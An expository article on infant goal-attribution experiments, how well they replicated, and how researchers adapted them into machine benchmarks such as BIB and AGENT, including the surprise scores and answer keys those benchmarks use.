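# Testing Machine Learners on Infant Goal Attribution Tasks

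## What are infant goal attribution tasks, and why give them to machines?

Infant goal attribution tasks are experiments in developmental psychology that test whether babies explain an agent's actions by its goals. Because babies in their first year cannot answer questions, the experimenter shows a baby the same short scene several times, changes one thing about it, and measures how long the baby looks at each of two continuations. Many of these tasks are based on two experiments from the 1990s, one about a hand reaching for toys and one about a circle jumping over a barrier. Since 2021, researchers have rebuilt such scenes to test whether neural networks and other computer models, after being shown an agent's actions, predict the same behavior that babies expect.

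The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the reaching experiment in 1998. Babies watched a curtained stage with two toys side by side. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a version with a ball on the left and a bear on the right. A hand came out, grasped the ball and stayed there until the trial ended. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes the rest of the procedure, which many laboratories have since borrowed. The hand repeated the reach until the baby habituated, meaning that looking time fell to a level the experimenter had fixed beforehand. Then the experimenter swapped the toys. In some test trials the hand took a new path to the ball, and in others it took the old path and grasped the bear. Nine-month-olds and 6-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, and 5-month-olds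 showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Woodward also replaced the hand with inanimate objects and found that neither contact with the toy nor a grasping motion was enough to produce the pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an object about the size of the arm touched the toy, and 6-month-olds did not show it when an object with digits closed them around the toy.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds a computer animation of a small circle and a large circle on either side of a tall barrier. The small circle repeatedly jumped over the barrier to join the large one until the babies habituated. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle moved straight to the large circle, and in the other it jumped as before. The babies looked longer at the jump, which was now unnecessary.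 In a control condition, the barrier was out of the small circle's way from the start, so the jump never served a purpose, and the babies showed no such difference in looking time. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, take this to mean that the babies in the control condition could make no sense of the jump and so formed no further expectations about the small circle. Gergely Csibra and colleagues obtained similar results with 9-month-olds in 1999.

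The 1995 paper's argument depended on removing the barrier. Earlier researchers had credited babies with understanding intentions because babies could tell agents from other things and used gestures to get what they wanted. Gergely and colleagues objected that simpler psychological processes could explain both. They argued that a convincing test had to show a baby working out the most rational action for an agent in a situation the baby had not yet seen.

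A machine must make three inferences to reproduce these results. The first is a goal preference, meaning that an agent consistently chooses one object over another, wherever the objects are. Babies tie such a preference to a particular individual. In a 2007 experiment that Gandhi and colleagues summarize, 9- and 13-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a toy that the same actor had earlier passed over, but formed no expectation when a different actor reached. The second is the efficiency expectation, that an agent takes the most efficient available route to its goal. The third is which things are agents at all. Woodward's babies distinguished a hand from an inanimate object, but babies can also treat nonhuman things as agents. In other experiments, they attributed preferences to a box that seemed to move by itself.

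### Violation of expectation

Both experiments use violation of expectation, a method for inferring what an observer expected from greater surprise at one outcome than at another. Researchers use the word "surprise" by convention, but babies rarely make a surprised face at these events, and the experimenter records how long they look. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies in which a trial ran until the baby looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, or until the trial reached its time limit. Some babies saw the expected outcome first and others saw the unexpected one first, to cancel out any effect of order. The trials before the test are called familiarization. In habituation, a version of familiarization, the number of trials depends on how quickly the baby's looking declines.

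Babies might look longer at an event only because it is new. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues addressed this problem in a 1985 experiment about hidden objects. They habituated 5.5-month-olds to a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, then put a box in its path. In one test event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though there were no box. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already watched that movement until their looking declined.

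Designers therefore make the unexpected outcome look more like familiarization than the expected outcome does. In the barrier experiment, the needless jump follows the old path exactly, while the straight line is new to the baby. A baby who responded only to visual novelty would look longer at the straight line. Babies looked longer at the jump, which rules out that explanation. A liking for familiar sights could still produce this result, but babies in the control condition had also habituated to the jump and showed no such liking.

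The reaching experiment is harder to interpret. Each of its test outcomes changes one thing, either the path of the hand or the toy it grasps. A baby who noticed only what the hand touched would look longer when it grasped the bear, because that was new, without considering what the agent preferred. In response, Margoni and colleagues cite later experiments by Yuyan Luo and Baillargeon. In these, the agent grasped the same toy in the same way during familiarization, but the other toy was either absent or hidden from the agent, so the agent had no choice to make. Babies then looked equally at the two test outcomes. If they had been recording only which toy the agent grasped, they would have looked longer at the new toy, as Woodward's babies did. This is good evidence for the preference interpretation, although it comes from a laboratory committed to the method, and Margoni and colleagues state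 that their review is not neutral about theory.

Kunin and colleagues ran a broader check using 76 studies of babies' expectations about objects and agents, with 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months. The set doesn't include either of the founding experiments, but it includes many of their follow-ups. For each study, the researchers measured the effect of violated expectation as looking time for the unexpected outcome minus looking time for the expected one. They measured the effect of visual novelty alone as looking time for the expected outcome minus looking time for the last familiarization trial, since the expected outcome always contained something visually new. Unexpected outcomes added about 2.1 seconds of looking and visual novelty about 1.7 seconds. These effects were 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, too close to tell apart.

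Babies' response to unexpected outcomes seems to differ from their response to visual novelty, because the same circumstances don't strengthen or weaken both. Studies that habituated babies, instead of showing them a fixed number of trials, found a larger response to visual novelty but not to unexpected outcomes. The same was true of babies who habituated faster. Older babies responded less to unexpected outcomes but not less to visual novelty, though this may be because their experiments were harder. The average response to unexpected outcomes is also small, at 0.29 standard deviations. Looking times overlap so much that one baby's reveal little, so the evidence comes from group averages. One correction for unpublished studies lowers the figure to 0.17.

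Longer looking shows that babies told the two outcomes apart and, with the right controls, that an expectation caused the difference. It doesn't show what they expected. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes the main disagreement. Gergely and Csibra developed the view that babies in their first year connect an action, a goal and the physical obstacles between them, and assume that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal. On this view, babies need not credit the circle with a desire or a belief. Other psychologists count even this simpler understanding as an understanding of minds. Babies would look longer at the needless jump whether or not they credited the circle with a desire or a belief.

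Babies may also look longer at an event because it violates an expectation that is wrong. Margoni and colleagues describe 7.5-month-olds who looked longer when a box stayed balanced with only the middle third of its base on a narrow support. A real box would stay up, but babies of that age seem to expect it to fall unless at least half of its base is supported. The same caution applies to goals, because an agent that switches toys or takes a detour has done nothing impossible. Equal looking is ambiguous too, since a baby may have the relevant knowledge but miss the detail that matters.

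Looking time is also limited by when it is measured. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* points out that it is measured after the event, unlike predictive gaze, where the baby's eyes move to the target before the hand arrives. A baby who looks longer at a surprising reach may have predicted the other reach, or may only have found this one odd once it had happened. Paulus (2022) argued that researchers should stop using the method altogether, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool for infant research. How well particular findings hold up in new samples is a separate question from whether the design's logic is sound.

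### How little an observer needs to see

The circles in the barrier experiment have no faces or limbs, and the idea of using such figures is half a century older. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them frame by frame so that they appeared to move around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They showed the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to "write down what happened in the picture". One viewer described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen viewers told a connected story.

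A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so their doing so isn't evidence that people do this spontaneously, but the agreement among their descriptions is informative. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or used a similar word. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel attributed these interpretations to how the shapes moved. For example, the small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they often move together and enter and leave the scene together. When a third group watched the film in reverse, nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The shapes were the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the order and manner of their movements.

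Later researchers worked out which movements make a shape look alive. According to Torabian and Grossman, people tend to see a shape as alive when it starts moving, speeds up or turns without anything having touched it. One moving shape on a blank background is enough. A short line that changes direction looks less alive if it doesn't turn to point along its new path. Heider and Simmel's viewers were adults with years of experience with stories, but babies respond to some of the same sparse cues. At 3 months, they treat a cone as the goal of a self-propelled box that keeps moving toward it, and they look longer if the box then approaches a different object.

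Heider and Simmel said they were not studying whether their viewers were correct, and it is hard to say what being correct about a cardboard triangle would mean. The same is true of most of the animations that researchers now show to machines. Their "expected" and "unexpected" labels record what an observer with certain assumptions would predict.

### Inductive bias

During familiarization in Woodward's experiment the hand always went to the ball, and the ball was always on the left. "It reaches for the ball" and "it reaches to the left" both fit every trial. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

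P(ball | reaches) / P(left | reaches) = [P(reaches | ball) / P(reaches | left)] × [P(ball) / P(left)]

The left-hand side is the odds between the two explanations after the baby has seen the reaches, and the last term is the odds before. If both explanations predict the reaches equally well, the middle term equals one, no matter how many trials the baby sees. A baby who expects the hand to follow the ball after the swap must therefore have favored objects over places before seeing any reaches. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias, which is an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well.

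The barrier experiment involves a different bias. While the barrier is there, the small circle's behavior fits both "it jumps on its way to the large circle" and "it takes the shortest open route to the large circle." An observer who assumes that agents act efficiently expects it to move in a straight line once the barrier is gone. The assumption also helps the observer identify the goal, since the detour over the barrier makes sense only if the small circle is trying to reach something on the other side. Gandhi and colleagues note that a family of computer models works this way, treating an agent as a rational but imperfect planner and finding the goal that would best explain its behavior.

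An inductive bias can come from experience. Three-month-olds mostly cannot yet reach and grasp, and they ordinarily form no expectation in the reaching task. In one experiment that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, babies of that age first played with toys while wearing Velcro mittens that let them pick things up. They then expected an experimenter wearing the same kind of mitten to keep reaching for the same toy. Babies who had only watched someone else use the mittens did not form this expectation. But babies also attribute goals to moving shapes and to actions that no human body could perform, so experience of performing the same action cannot be the only source of the bias.

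Machines make it possible to test such assumptions directly, because a researcher can decide what to build into a model and what to show it in training. Gandhi and colleagues complain that machine-learning systems usually aim to predict an outcome, such as a click, without learning about the goals behind it. They built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) to test whether models learn about goals, using scenes that babies can watch too. Another group released a similar benchmark, AGENT, the same year. A model has no looking time, so researchers use a surprise score, which measures how badly the model predicted an outcome. The infant design helps to diagnose errors. A model that has learned only "it goes left" will give the old path to the new toy a lower surprise score than the new path to the old toy, the reverse of how Woodward's babies responded. However, a model that predicts the next video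 frame may give a high score just because the picture has changed. Kunin and colleagues recommend modeling visual novelty and violated expectation separately, since babies respond to them separately.

The comparison also matters for value learning, the effort to infer from behavior or other evidence what people want, so that a machine can act on it. The same behavior can fit many combinations of goals and competence. Someone who walks the long way home may like the river or may not know the shorter street, and watching more walks may not show which is true. People usually settle on one explanation quickly, and researchers want to know what assumptions let them do so.

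## How well have the infant findings replicated?

The infant findings have replicated unevenly. Several laboratories have found that babies look longer when an agent switches to a new object or takes a needless detour, but the average effect and most of the studies are small. Two coordinated replications tested later claims that built on those results, and neither found the original effect. One tested where babies look before a reach ends, and the other tested whether they prefer helpful characters.

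### Reaching for the same object

*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012) lists follow-ups that reproduced Woodward's reaching result with pointing, poking, lifting and gazing, and with self-propelled boxes in place of hands. These conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials, show that the effect doesn't depend on one stage and one pair of toys. They are weaker evidence of the effect's size, because laboratories may not publish variations that fail.

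The pooled analysis by Kunin and colleagues is the best guide to the size of the effect, but its average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37) combines experiments about agents with experiments about physical objects, so it isn't an estimate for goals alone. The evidence on whether laboratories left weak results unpublished is mixed. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which is consistent with such a bias, but a second method, which models how the chance of publication depends on statistical significance, found no sign of it. The analysis is also not fully independent of the studies it pools. Shari Liu, one of its four authors, is first author of eight of the 33 papers, and those eight supplied nearly a quarter of the babies, counting control conditions.

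The 76 experiments averaged 25 babies each. An effect of that size is hard to detect with so few babies, so some attempts would fail even if every finding were real. For the same reason, a single positive result from a small experiment is weak evidence that a finding is real.

Results also vary with age. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe them as fairly consistent from about 5 months and mixed before that. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalyzed data from babies too young to reach for and grasp things, and found that under some conditions they expect people to pursue particular objects, even without practice at reaching. The mixed results may come from scenes that don't make clear whether the hand is going to an object or to a place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) found that 3-month-olds could learn either kind of goal, but learned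 neither from passive movements.

### Simpler explanations for longer looking

A baby might look longer at the new object only because the action now ends somewhere new. In Luo and Baillargeon's one-object experiments, babies looked equally at both outcomes, which counts against this explanation. The researchers concluded that the babies had identified a goal but could not tell whether the agent would prefer it to the new object.

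Hernik and Southgate suspected that the babies had not identified a goal. An agent that goes straight to the only object around gives little evidence that it is trying to get there. They tested this with 32 nine-month-olds, who watched a red block approach a single target four times. For half of the babies, a brick wall stood in the way and the block went around it. The width of the wall, and so the detour, changed from trial to trial. The other babies saw the block take the same curved paths with no wall. Then the target moved to the other side of the screen and a new object took its place.

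Babies who had seen the wall looked for 10.8 seconds on average when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one, and 12 of the 16 showed this pattern. Without the wall, the averages were 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, and seven of 16 looked longer when the block went to the new object. If babies need to know the agent's preference, neither group should have expected anything, because neither had seen the block choose between objects. In a second experiment, Hernik and Southgate used a short wall as a control, and babies again did not look longer when the block went to the new object (7.6 seconds against 9.7 for the old one).

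This result counts against two simpler explanations. All the groups saw the block end up beside the same target equally often, so the wall should not have mattered if babies had merely learned to associate the two or noticed a new endpoint. The result also complicates the idea of a goal preference. Babies may expect an agent to keep going for the same object because they think it still has the same goal, without inferring that it prefers that object to another. Most machine tests show the agent choosing between two objects, so they cannot separate these interpretations.

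However, the groups were small, and the effect in the wall group was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, about twice the pooled average. Small published studies often overestimate effects.

Visual novelty is the other common explanation. Kunin and colleagues' finding that it varies separately from violated expectation counts against it, as does some evidence from measures other than looking time. Southgate, Begus and colleagues (2014), in *Goal representation in the infant brain*, recorded blood-oxygen changes through the scalps of 18 nine-month-olds as a red cone went around a barrier to collect one of two shapes. The cone collected one shape twice, then either that shape again or the other one. The researchers varied the route separately, so the cone could take an old path to a new goal or a new path to an old goal. An area over the left parietal cortex responded more to new goals than to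 repeated ones. Adults show a similar response in about the same place. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, found that 6-month-olds looked toward other people more when the experimenter had secretly exchanged one object for another, which suggests that babies' social behavior may also help distinguish violated expectation from novelty.

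A preference for familiar sights is harder to rule out in general, because researchers don't fully understand when babies prefer the familiar and when they prefer the new. According to the leading model, the preference depends on the baby's age, the complexity of the picture and how long the baby has already looked at it. The large project *ManyBabies 5* was designed to test all three factors.

### Predicting a reach before it ends

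In 2012 Erin Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds could use a goal to predict an action. The babies saw a hand grasp one of two toys three times. The toys then traded places, and the hand set out again but stopped before its direction showed which toy it was heading for. The babies looked to the toy it had grasped before, now in its new position, but they did not do this for a mechanical claw. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, published the same year, Moritz Daum and colleagues instead found that babies of 9 and 12 months who watched an animated fish swim behind a screen looked toward the place where it had gone before. Only 3-year-olds and adults looked toward its old target.

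Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to find out which difference in procedure was responsible. In five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, they turned the fish study into the hand study step by step. They started with the fish and the screen, removed the screen, replaced the fish with a hand, and matched the timing. The original videos were not available, so for the last experiment they filmed new ones with a hand, a red ball and a green frog, to match the originals as closely as possible.

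In every experiment, the babies learned during familiarization to look ahead to the right toy. After the swap, they tended to look ahead to the old location. In the closest copy of the 2012 study, they made 66 predictive looks to the old location and 44 to the old toy. This count treats several looks by one baby as independent evidence. When Ganglmayer and colleagues compared each baby's rates instead, the difference was not statistically significant. Scored by Cannon and Woodward's method, the babies were at chance. The closest copy therefore shows that the babies didn't predict the goal, but it doesn't clearly show that they predicted the path.

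A second laboratory showed both a hand and an animated pig to 34 eleven-month-olds, 35 children aged 32 months and 35 adults. The 11-month-olds were at chance with the hand but looked toward the old path with the pig. Across all six infant experiments, 178 babies made 423 predictive looks toward the old location and 258 toward the old toy. As a correlation, the effect is −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.09), where a negative number means a bias toward the location. FORRT's *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this attempt to replicate the 2012 study as failed and records no others.

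The adults' results make the failure harder to interpret. Adults predicted that the pig would go to its old target, but with the hand they looked at the old location, as the babies did. Adults know that people reach for things because they want them, so this test can't be a clean measure of that knowledge. Ganglmayer and colleagues suggest that a lone hand seen from above may be too abstract, and they cite experiments in which babies did predict a goal when they could see the whole person. It is therefore reasonable to think that babies could fail this test and still understand goals, but that doesn't make the 2012 result more reliable.

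### Taking the efficient path

The efficiency expectation has support from more than one research group. Besides the original barrier experiment, Skerry and Spelke (2014) cite work by Csibra and colleagues, Kamewari and colleagues, and Phillips and Wellman. Together, these experiments used animated shapes, people and robots.

Liu and Elizabeth Spelke (2017) addressed a weakness in the barrier experiment by lowering the barrier instead of removing it. When the barrier is removed, the efficient path is a straight line, so a baby who simply expected things to move in straight lines would also look longer at the jump. In the new version, the agent either made a lower jump that just cleared the barrier or repeated its old high jump. Both paths were curved, and only the lower one was new to the babies. Six-month-olds looked longer at the old high jump. The study tested 60 babies across three experiments.

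Even younger babies expect efficient action in some scenes. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) reports five experiments in which 152 three-month-olds saw a person reach over and around obstacles. The babies looked longer at an inefficient reach when the person's touch changed the object, but had no strong tendency to do so when the person only picked it up. The longer looking disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the reach from the change. So at 3 months the expectation seems to depend on whether the baby can see that the action causes something.

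Results conflict for agents that were inefficient from the start. The 12-month-olds in the 1995 control condition formed no expectation about a circle that had jumped for no reason. Hernik and Southgate cite several later studies with the same result, and found the same in babies in their own study who saw a pointless detour. But Liu and Spelke found that 6-month-olds expected efficient action even from an agent that had acted inefficiently.

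These results support different theories. Gergely and Csibra hold that babies recognize a goal by the efficiency of the action, so when an agent wastes effort, babies can't identify a goal and have no basis for predicting what it will do. Liu and Spelke hold that babies assume agents in general minimize effort, and that a few wasteful actions by one agent don't overturn this assumption. The scenes also differed in a way that may matter. Liu and Spelke's test gave the agent a new obstacle, whereas the 1995 control repeated a jump that had been pointless all along. The babies' ages differed too. Testing both kinds of scene at both ages would help settle this.

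### Preferring helpers to hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes. The shape tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies could then reach for either character. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian put the preference lower, at about two babies in three.

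Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed in 2012 that babies chose the helper because they had learned to associate it with bouncing. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, babies chose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point steadily uphill, so the babies may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top.

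*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports the results of ManyBabies 4, a preregistered project that ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The teams tested 1,018 babies and analyzed data from 567, who were aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.3% chose the helper. To check whether babies simply like things that push upward, the teams also ran a condition in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill. In that condition, 55.9% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

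A sample this large would easily have revealed a two-in-three preference. Babies of this age may have a much weaker preference, develop one later, or show one only in other scenes. In any case, the 2007 figures can't be a good estimate of what babies in general do.

This result has limited bearing on goal attribution. To choose the helper, a baby has to see what the climber is trying to do, see that the push serves that goal, remember which character did it, prefer that character for it, and act on that preference. A failure at any step would produce an even split, so the babies could have understood the scene without preferring the helper.

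### Why the measures disagree

Differences between samples of babies cannot explain all of the conflicting results, because the same babies can show the effect on one measure and not on another. Daum and colleagues recorded both looking time and predictive gaze. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a fish went to a new target, as Woodward's babies did, but they had not looked to the old target in advance. The two measures agreed only in children aged three and older.

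Predictive gaze tests are harder for babies than looking-time tests. In Ganglmayer and colleagues' closest replication, the hand moved for about a second and a half before it stopped, and the whole test clip lasted less than three seconds. In that time a baby had to recall the toy, find it in its new place and look there, after several trials in which looking at the other place had been correct. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward found in 2014 that 15-month-olds were slower to start looking toward the goal than toward the old location. Looking-time tests don't require any of this, because the baby has already seen how the action ended.

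Manual choice measures what a baby likes, not what it expects. It also yields only one answer per baby, and a baby may reach for the character on the right because it usually reaches to the right. Researchers can balance the sides across babies so that such habits don't favor either character, but they still add noise.

Looking times can also fail to show that infants distinguish two events. In Southgate and colleagues' study, infants' brain responses differed between new and repeated goals, but their looking times did not. However, each clip lasted a fixed 7.5 seconds, which left little room for looking times to differ.

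The choice of measure affects comparisons with machines. A neural network's prediction of an agent's next position is closer to predictive gaze, but researchers usually compare the network's errors with infants' looking times. A network that predicted the agent would go left again would match Ganglmayer's infants fairly well but not Woodward's.

### Which findings can serve as a standard

From about 6 months, the reaching result is reliable enough to use as a standard for the direction of the effect in a group of babies. The evidence comes from many laboratories and several kinds of agent, and the simplest alternative explanations have failed specific tests. The evidence isn't good enough to determine how much more surprised a machine should be by one outcome than by the other. It also doesn't establish that babies attribute a lasting preference rather than a goal that the agent hasn't yet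 given up.

The efficiency result is at least as firm, and the experiment's design is better because the unexpected action is the one babies have already seen many times. Both findings would still be worth testing in a large multi-laboratory replication using looking time.

Two groups of psychologists disagree about what babies expect of an agent that has always been inefficient. If a benchmark marks only one group's answer as correct, a model shouldn't lose credit for giving the other.

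The closest replication did not support the claim that 11-month-olds predict the goal of a lone reaching hand, so the claim shouldn't be used as a standard. A much larger replication of the hill experiment also failed to find the preference for helpers. Designers who want to test whether machines understand helping need evidence about what babies expect helpers and hinderers to do, which a baby's choice of character doesn't reveal.

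## How were the infant experiments turned into tests for machines?

BIB and AGENT turn the infant experiments into large sets of computer animations. A model watches an agent behave consistently during familiarization, then predicts step by step what the agent will do in a test trial. The designers pair an ending they labeled expected with one they labeled unexpected, and the model gets the pair right if its predictions are worse for the unexpected ending. AGENT's designers also checked their labels against adults' judgments.

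### One BIB episode from first frame to score

BIB's preference task is a version of Woodward's reaching experiment. A brown shape, the agent, moves around a 10 by 10 grid viewed from above, starting each trial in the same place. The grid contains two objects. In all eight familiarization trials, the agent moves to the same one, for example a gray heart, which stays in roughly the same area. In the test trial, the two objects trade places, and the agent either takes a new route to the heart or repeats its old route and reaches the other object.

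Gandhi and colleagues first tested networks based on ToMnet, a 2018 design that condenses an agent's past behavior into a short list of numbers. Each network combined that list with the current frame of the test trial to predict what came next. One network predicted the whole next frame, and its error was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. Two others predicted only the agent's next movement, and their error was the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in position. Each network then received the next real frame and predicted again, so a test trial of T steps produced T errors, e₁ to e_T.

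The surprise score S reduces these errors to one number, either the largest or the mean:

S = max(e₁, …, e_T)  or  S = (e₁ + … + e_T) / T

The researchers calculate S for both endings and check which is larger. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model gets right:

pairwise accuracy = (number of pairs with S(unexpected) > S(expected)) / (number of pairs)

A model that guesses scores 50%. A score far below 50% means the model consistently predicts the wrong ending. A model that had learned only "it goes left" would do this in the preference task.

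The choice between the largest and the mean error can reverse a result. Suppose a model's errors over four steps are 0.30, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 for the expected ending, and 0.20 at every step for the unexpected one. The model gets the pair wrong if scored by its largest error, which is higher for the expected ending (0.30 against 0.20), but right if scored by its mean error, which is higher for the unexpected ending (0.20 against 0.09).

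Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because the mean gave their networks lower scores. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) found the opposite on most tasks for a video transformer, a network that relates patches of different frames to one another. On the instrumental-action task, they reported 92.6% accuracy with the mean error and 84.7% with the largest. BIB's training set contains no unexpected endings, so researchers can only tell which measure gives higher accuracy from the test results. Choosing the measure that way slightly overstates how well a network does.

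Each task has 1,000 episodes, each with both endings. Gandhi and colleagues placed the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently nearer to or farther from the agent. A model that always expects the agent to go to the nearer object should therefore score about 50% on the preference task.

### BIB's tasks and their answer key

| Task | Familiarization | Ending labeled expected | Ending labeled unexpected |
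|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to the same object in about the same place | It goes to that object in its new place | It goes to the other object in the old place |
| Multi-agent | The agent goes to the same object in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the same object in varying places | It goes to the other object because walls enclose the first | It goes to the other object although it can reach both |
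| Efficient agent | The agent goes around a barrier to an object | With the barrier gone or moved, it takes an efficient path | It takes a needlessly long path |
| Inefficient agent | One agent goes around a barrier, and another makes the same detour with no barrier | The agent that was always inefficient takes an inefficient path | The agent that used to be efficient takes an inefficient path |
| Instrumental action | The agent puts a key in a lock to remove a green barrier, then goes to an object | It fetches the key only if the barrier blocks the object | It fetches the key when it doesn't need to |

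In three of these tasks, the label "expected" is misleading. Gandhi and colleagues write that an observer should have little or no expectation about what a new agent will choose, or about what an agent will do if its preferred object is out of reach or if it has always been inefficient. Pairwise scoring only checks whether the model is less surprised by the "expected" ending than by the other one, so it can't represent having no expectation.

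*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem with the multi-agent task. In the pair shown in the table, the new agent appears only in the ending labeled "expected". An observer who reacts to the unfamiliar shape will therefore seem to have the wrong expectation. Earlier infant experiments avoided this by showing the new agent in both endings.

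The answer key for agents that have always been inefficient follows the 1995 experiment, not Liu and Spelke's. An observer who expects every agent to be efficient would be about equally surprised by both endings and score near 50%. Stojnić and colleagues, most of whom had built BIB, later treated both predictions as reasonable. They also showed babies one inefficient agent that either became efficient or stayed inefficient, whereas the machine test compares two agents with different histories. A low score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstands agents.

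The efficient-agent task has better controls. In some pairs, the unexpected ending repeats the path from familiarization, which is now longer than it needs to be. In others, the agent takes an inefficient path that lasts as long as the efficient one, because the object starts closer. A model can't get these pairs right just by giving longer trials higher surprise scores. In some episodes the barrier moves instead of disappearing, so even the efficient path is curved, as it was with Liu and Spelke's lowered barrier.

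The instrumental-action task has three versions. The green barrier is absent in one and present but out of the way in another. In both, the correct prediction is that the agent goes straight to the object, so a model that ignores keys and barriers can score 100%. The third compares two cases, one where the agent fetches the key because the barrier blocks the object and one where it fetches the key for no reason. The same model would rate both about equally surprising and score around 50%. Its average over the three versions would still be about 83%, which could be mistaken for a good grasp of tool use if the scores weren't also reported separately.

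### What the models practice on

Before the test, a model can train on 28,000 background episodes. Gandhi and colleagues intend them as a generous substitute for the few trials in which a baby gets used to the display, so that a model isn't surprised merely by the shapes or by how they move. They don't forbid other training or built-in knowledge. The episodes have the same nine-trial format as the test and come from four tasks:

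- In 10,000 single-object episodes, an agent moves to one object, which appears in different places. A model can learn how agents move and how walls affect their paths.
- In 10,000 preference episodes, two objects are right beside the agent and it keeps choosing the same one.
- In 4,000 multi-agent episodes, a new agent replaces the first one partway through. There is only one object, close to the agent.
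- In 4,000 instrumental episodes, a green barrier surrounds the agent, which uses the key to get out and then moves to an object.

All of these episodes end as expected. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network therefore can't be trained on labeled examples of both endings. Such a network could learn to sort the videos by some visual difference, and its test score would then be weak evidence of what it predicts agents will do. Babies in these experiments don't get labeled examples either.

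The training tasks also teach separately some skills that the tests require together. In the preference test, the objects are some distance away, so a model has to combine what it learned about lasting choices with what it learned about finding a path. The multi-agent test has two objects instead of one, and the new agent arrives only at the end. In the instrumental test, the barrier surrounds the object instead of the agent. A model that learned "fetch the key when green surrounds you" has to infer that the barrier matters because it blocks the way.

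Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, checked how much the training tasks depend on one another. They trained their network on all four tasks and on each of the 14 smaller combinations. With all four, it scored 75% on the multi-agent test. With 12 of the smaller combinations, that score fell by at least 19 points, most of the way to chance. The score stayed high with the other two, which both included the preference and multi-agent tasks, as one would expect if the network had to combine them.

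Results on the other tests give less support to the design. The network scored at chance on the preference test whatever it trained on, so the experiment can't show whether combining skills would help there. On the instrumental test, it did about 16 points better after training only on single-object episodes, which contain no keys or green barriers. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute such gains to a shortcut. A network that hasn't learned about blocking barriers ignores them, which is correct in two of the test's three versions.

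### AGENT's four scenarios

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built *AGENT* from three-dimensional scenes with walls, ramps, gaps, doors and bridges. Like BIB, it tests goal preferences and efficient action. It leaves out multiple agents and tools but adds tests of two other inferences that infant researchers had studied.

In the goal-preference scenario, an agent goes to one of two objects during familiarization. In the expected test video it goes to the same object again, and in the surprising one it goes to the other. The objects swap places in only half of the test videos, so a model can't succeed by always expecting the agent to go to the same place, or always to the other place. The designers also put the preferred object behind a harder obstacle than before in some trials and made it the easier object to reach in others. A model that expects the agent to repeat its old movement,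 or to choose whatever is easiest, will get some trials wrong.

The efficiency scenario is based on the experiment with the circle and the barrier. The agent first jumps over or goes around an obstacle, and in the simplest test the obstacle is gone. A model could pass this test by learning that agents jump whenever an obstacle is present. So in other trials the obstacle remains, but it is smaller, is out of the way, or has a door or a bridge. A model could also learn to expect the straightest path and ignore obstacles. To detect this, one kind of surprising video shows the agent moving straight through a solid wall.

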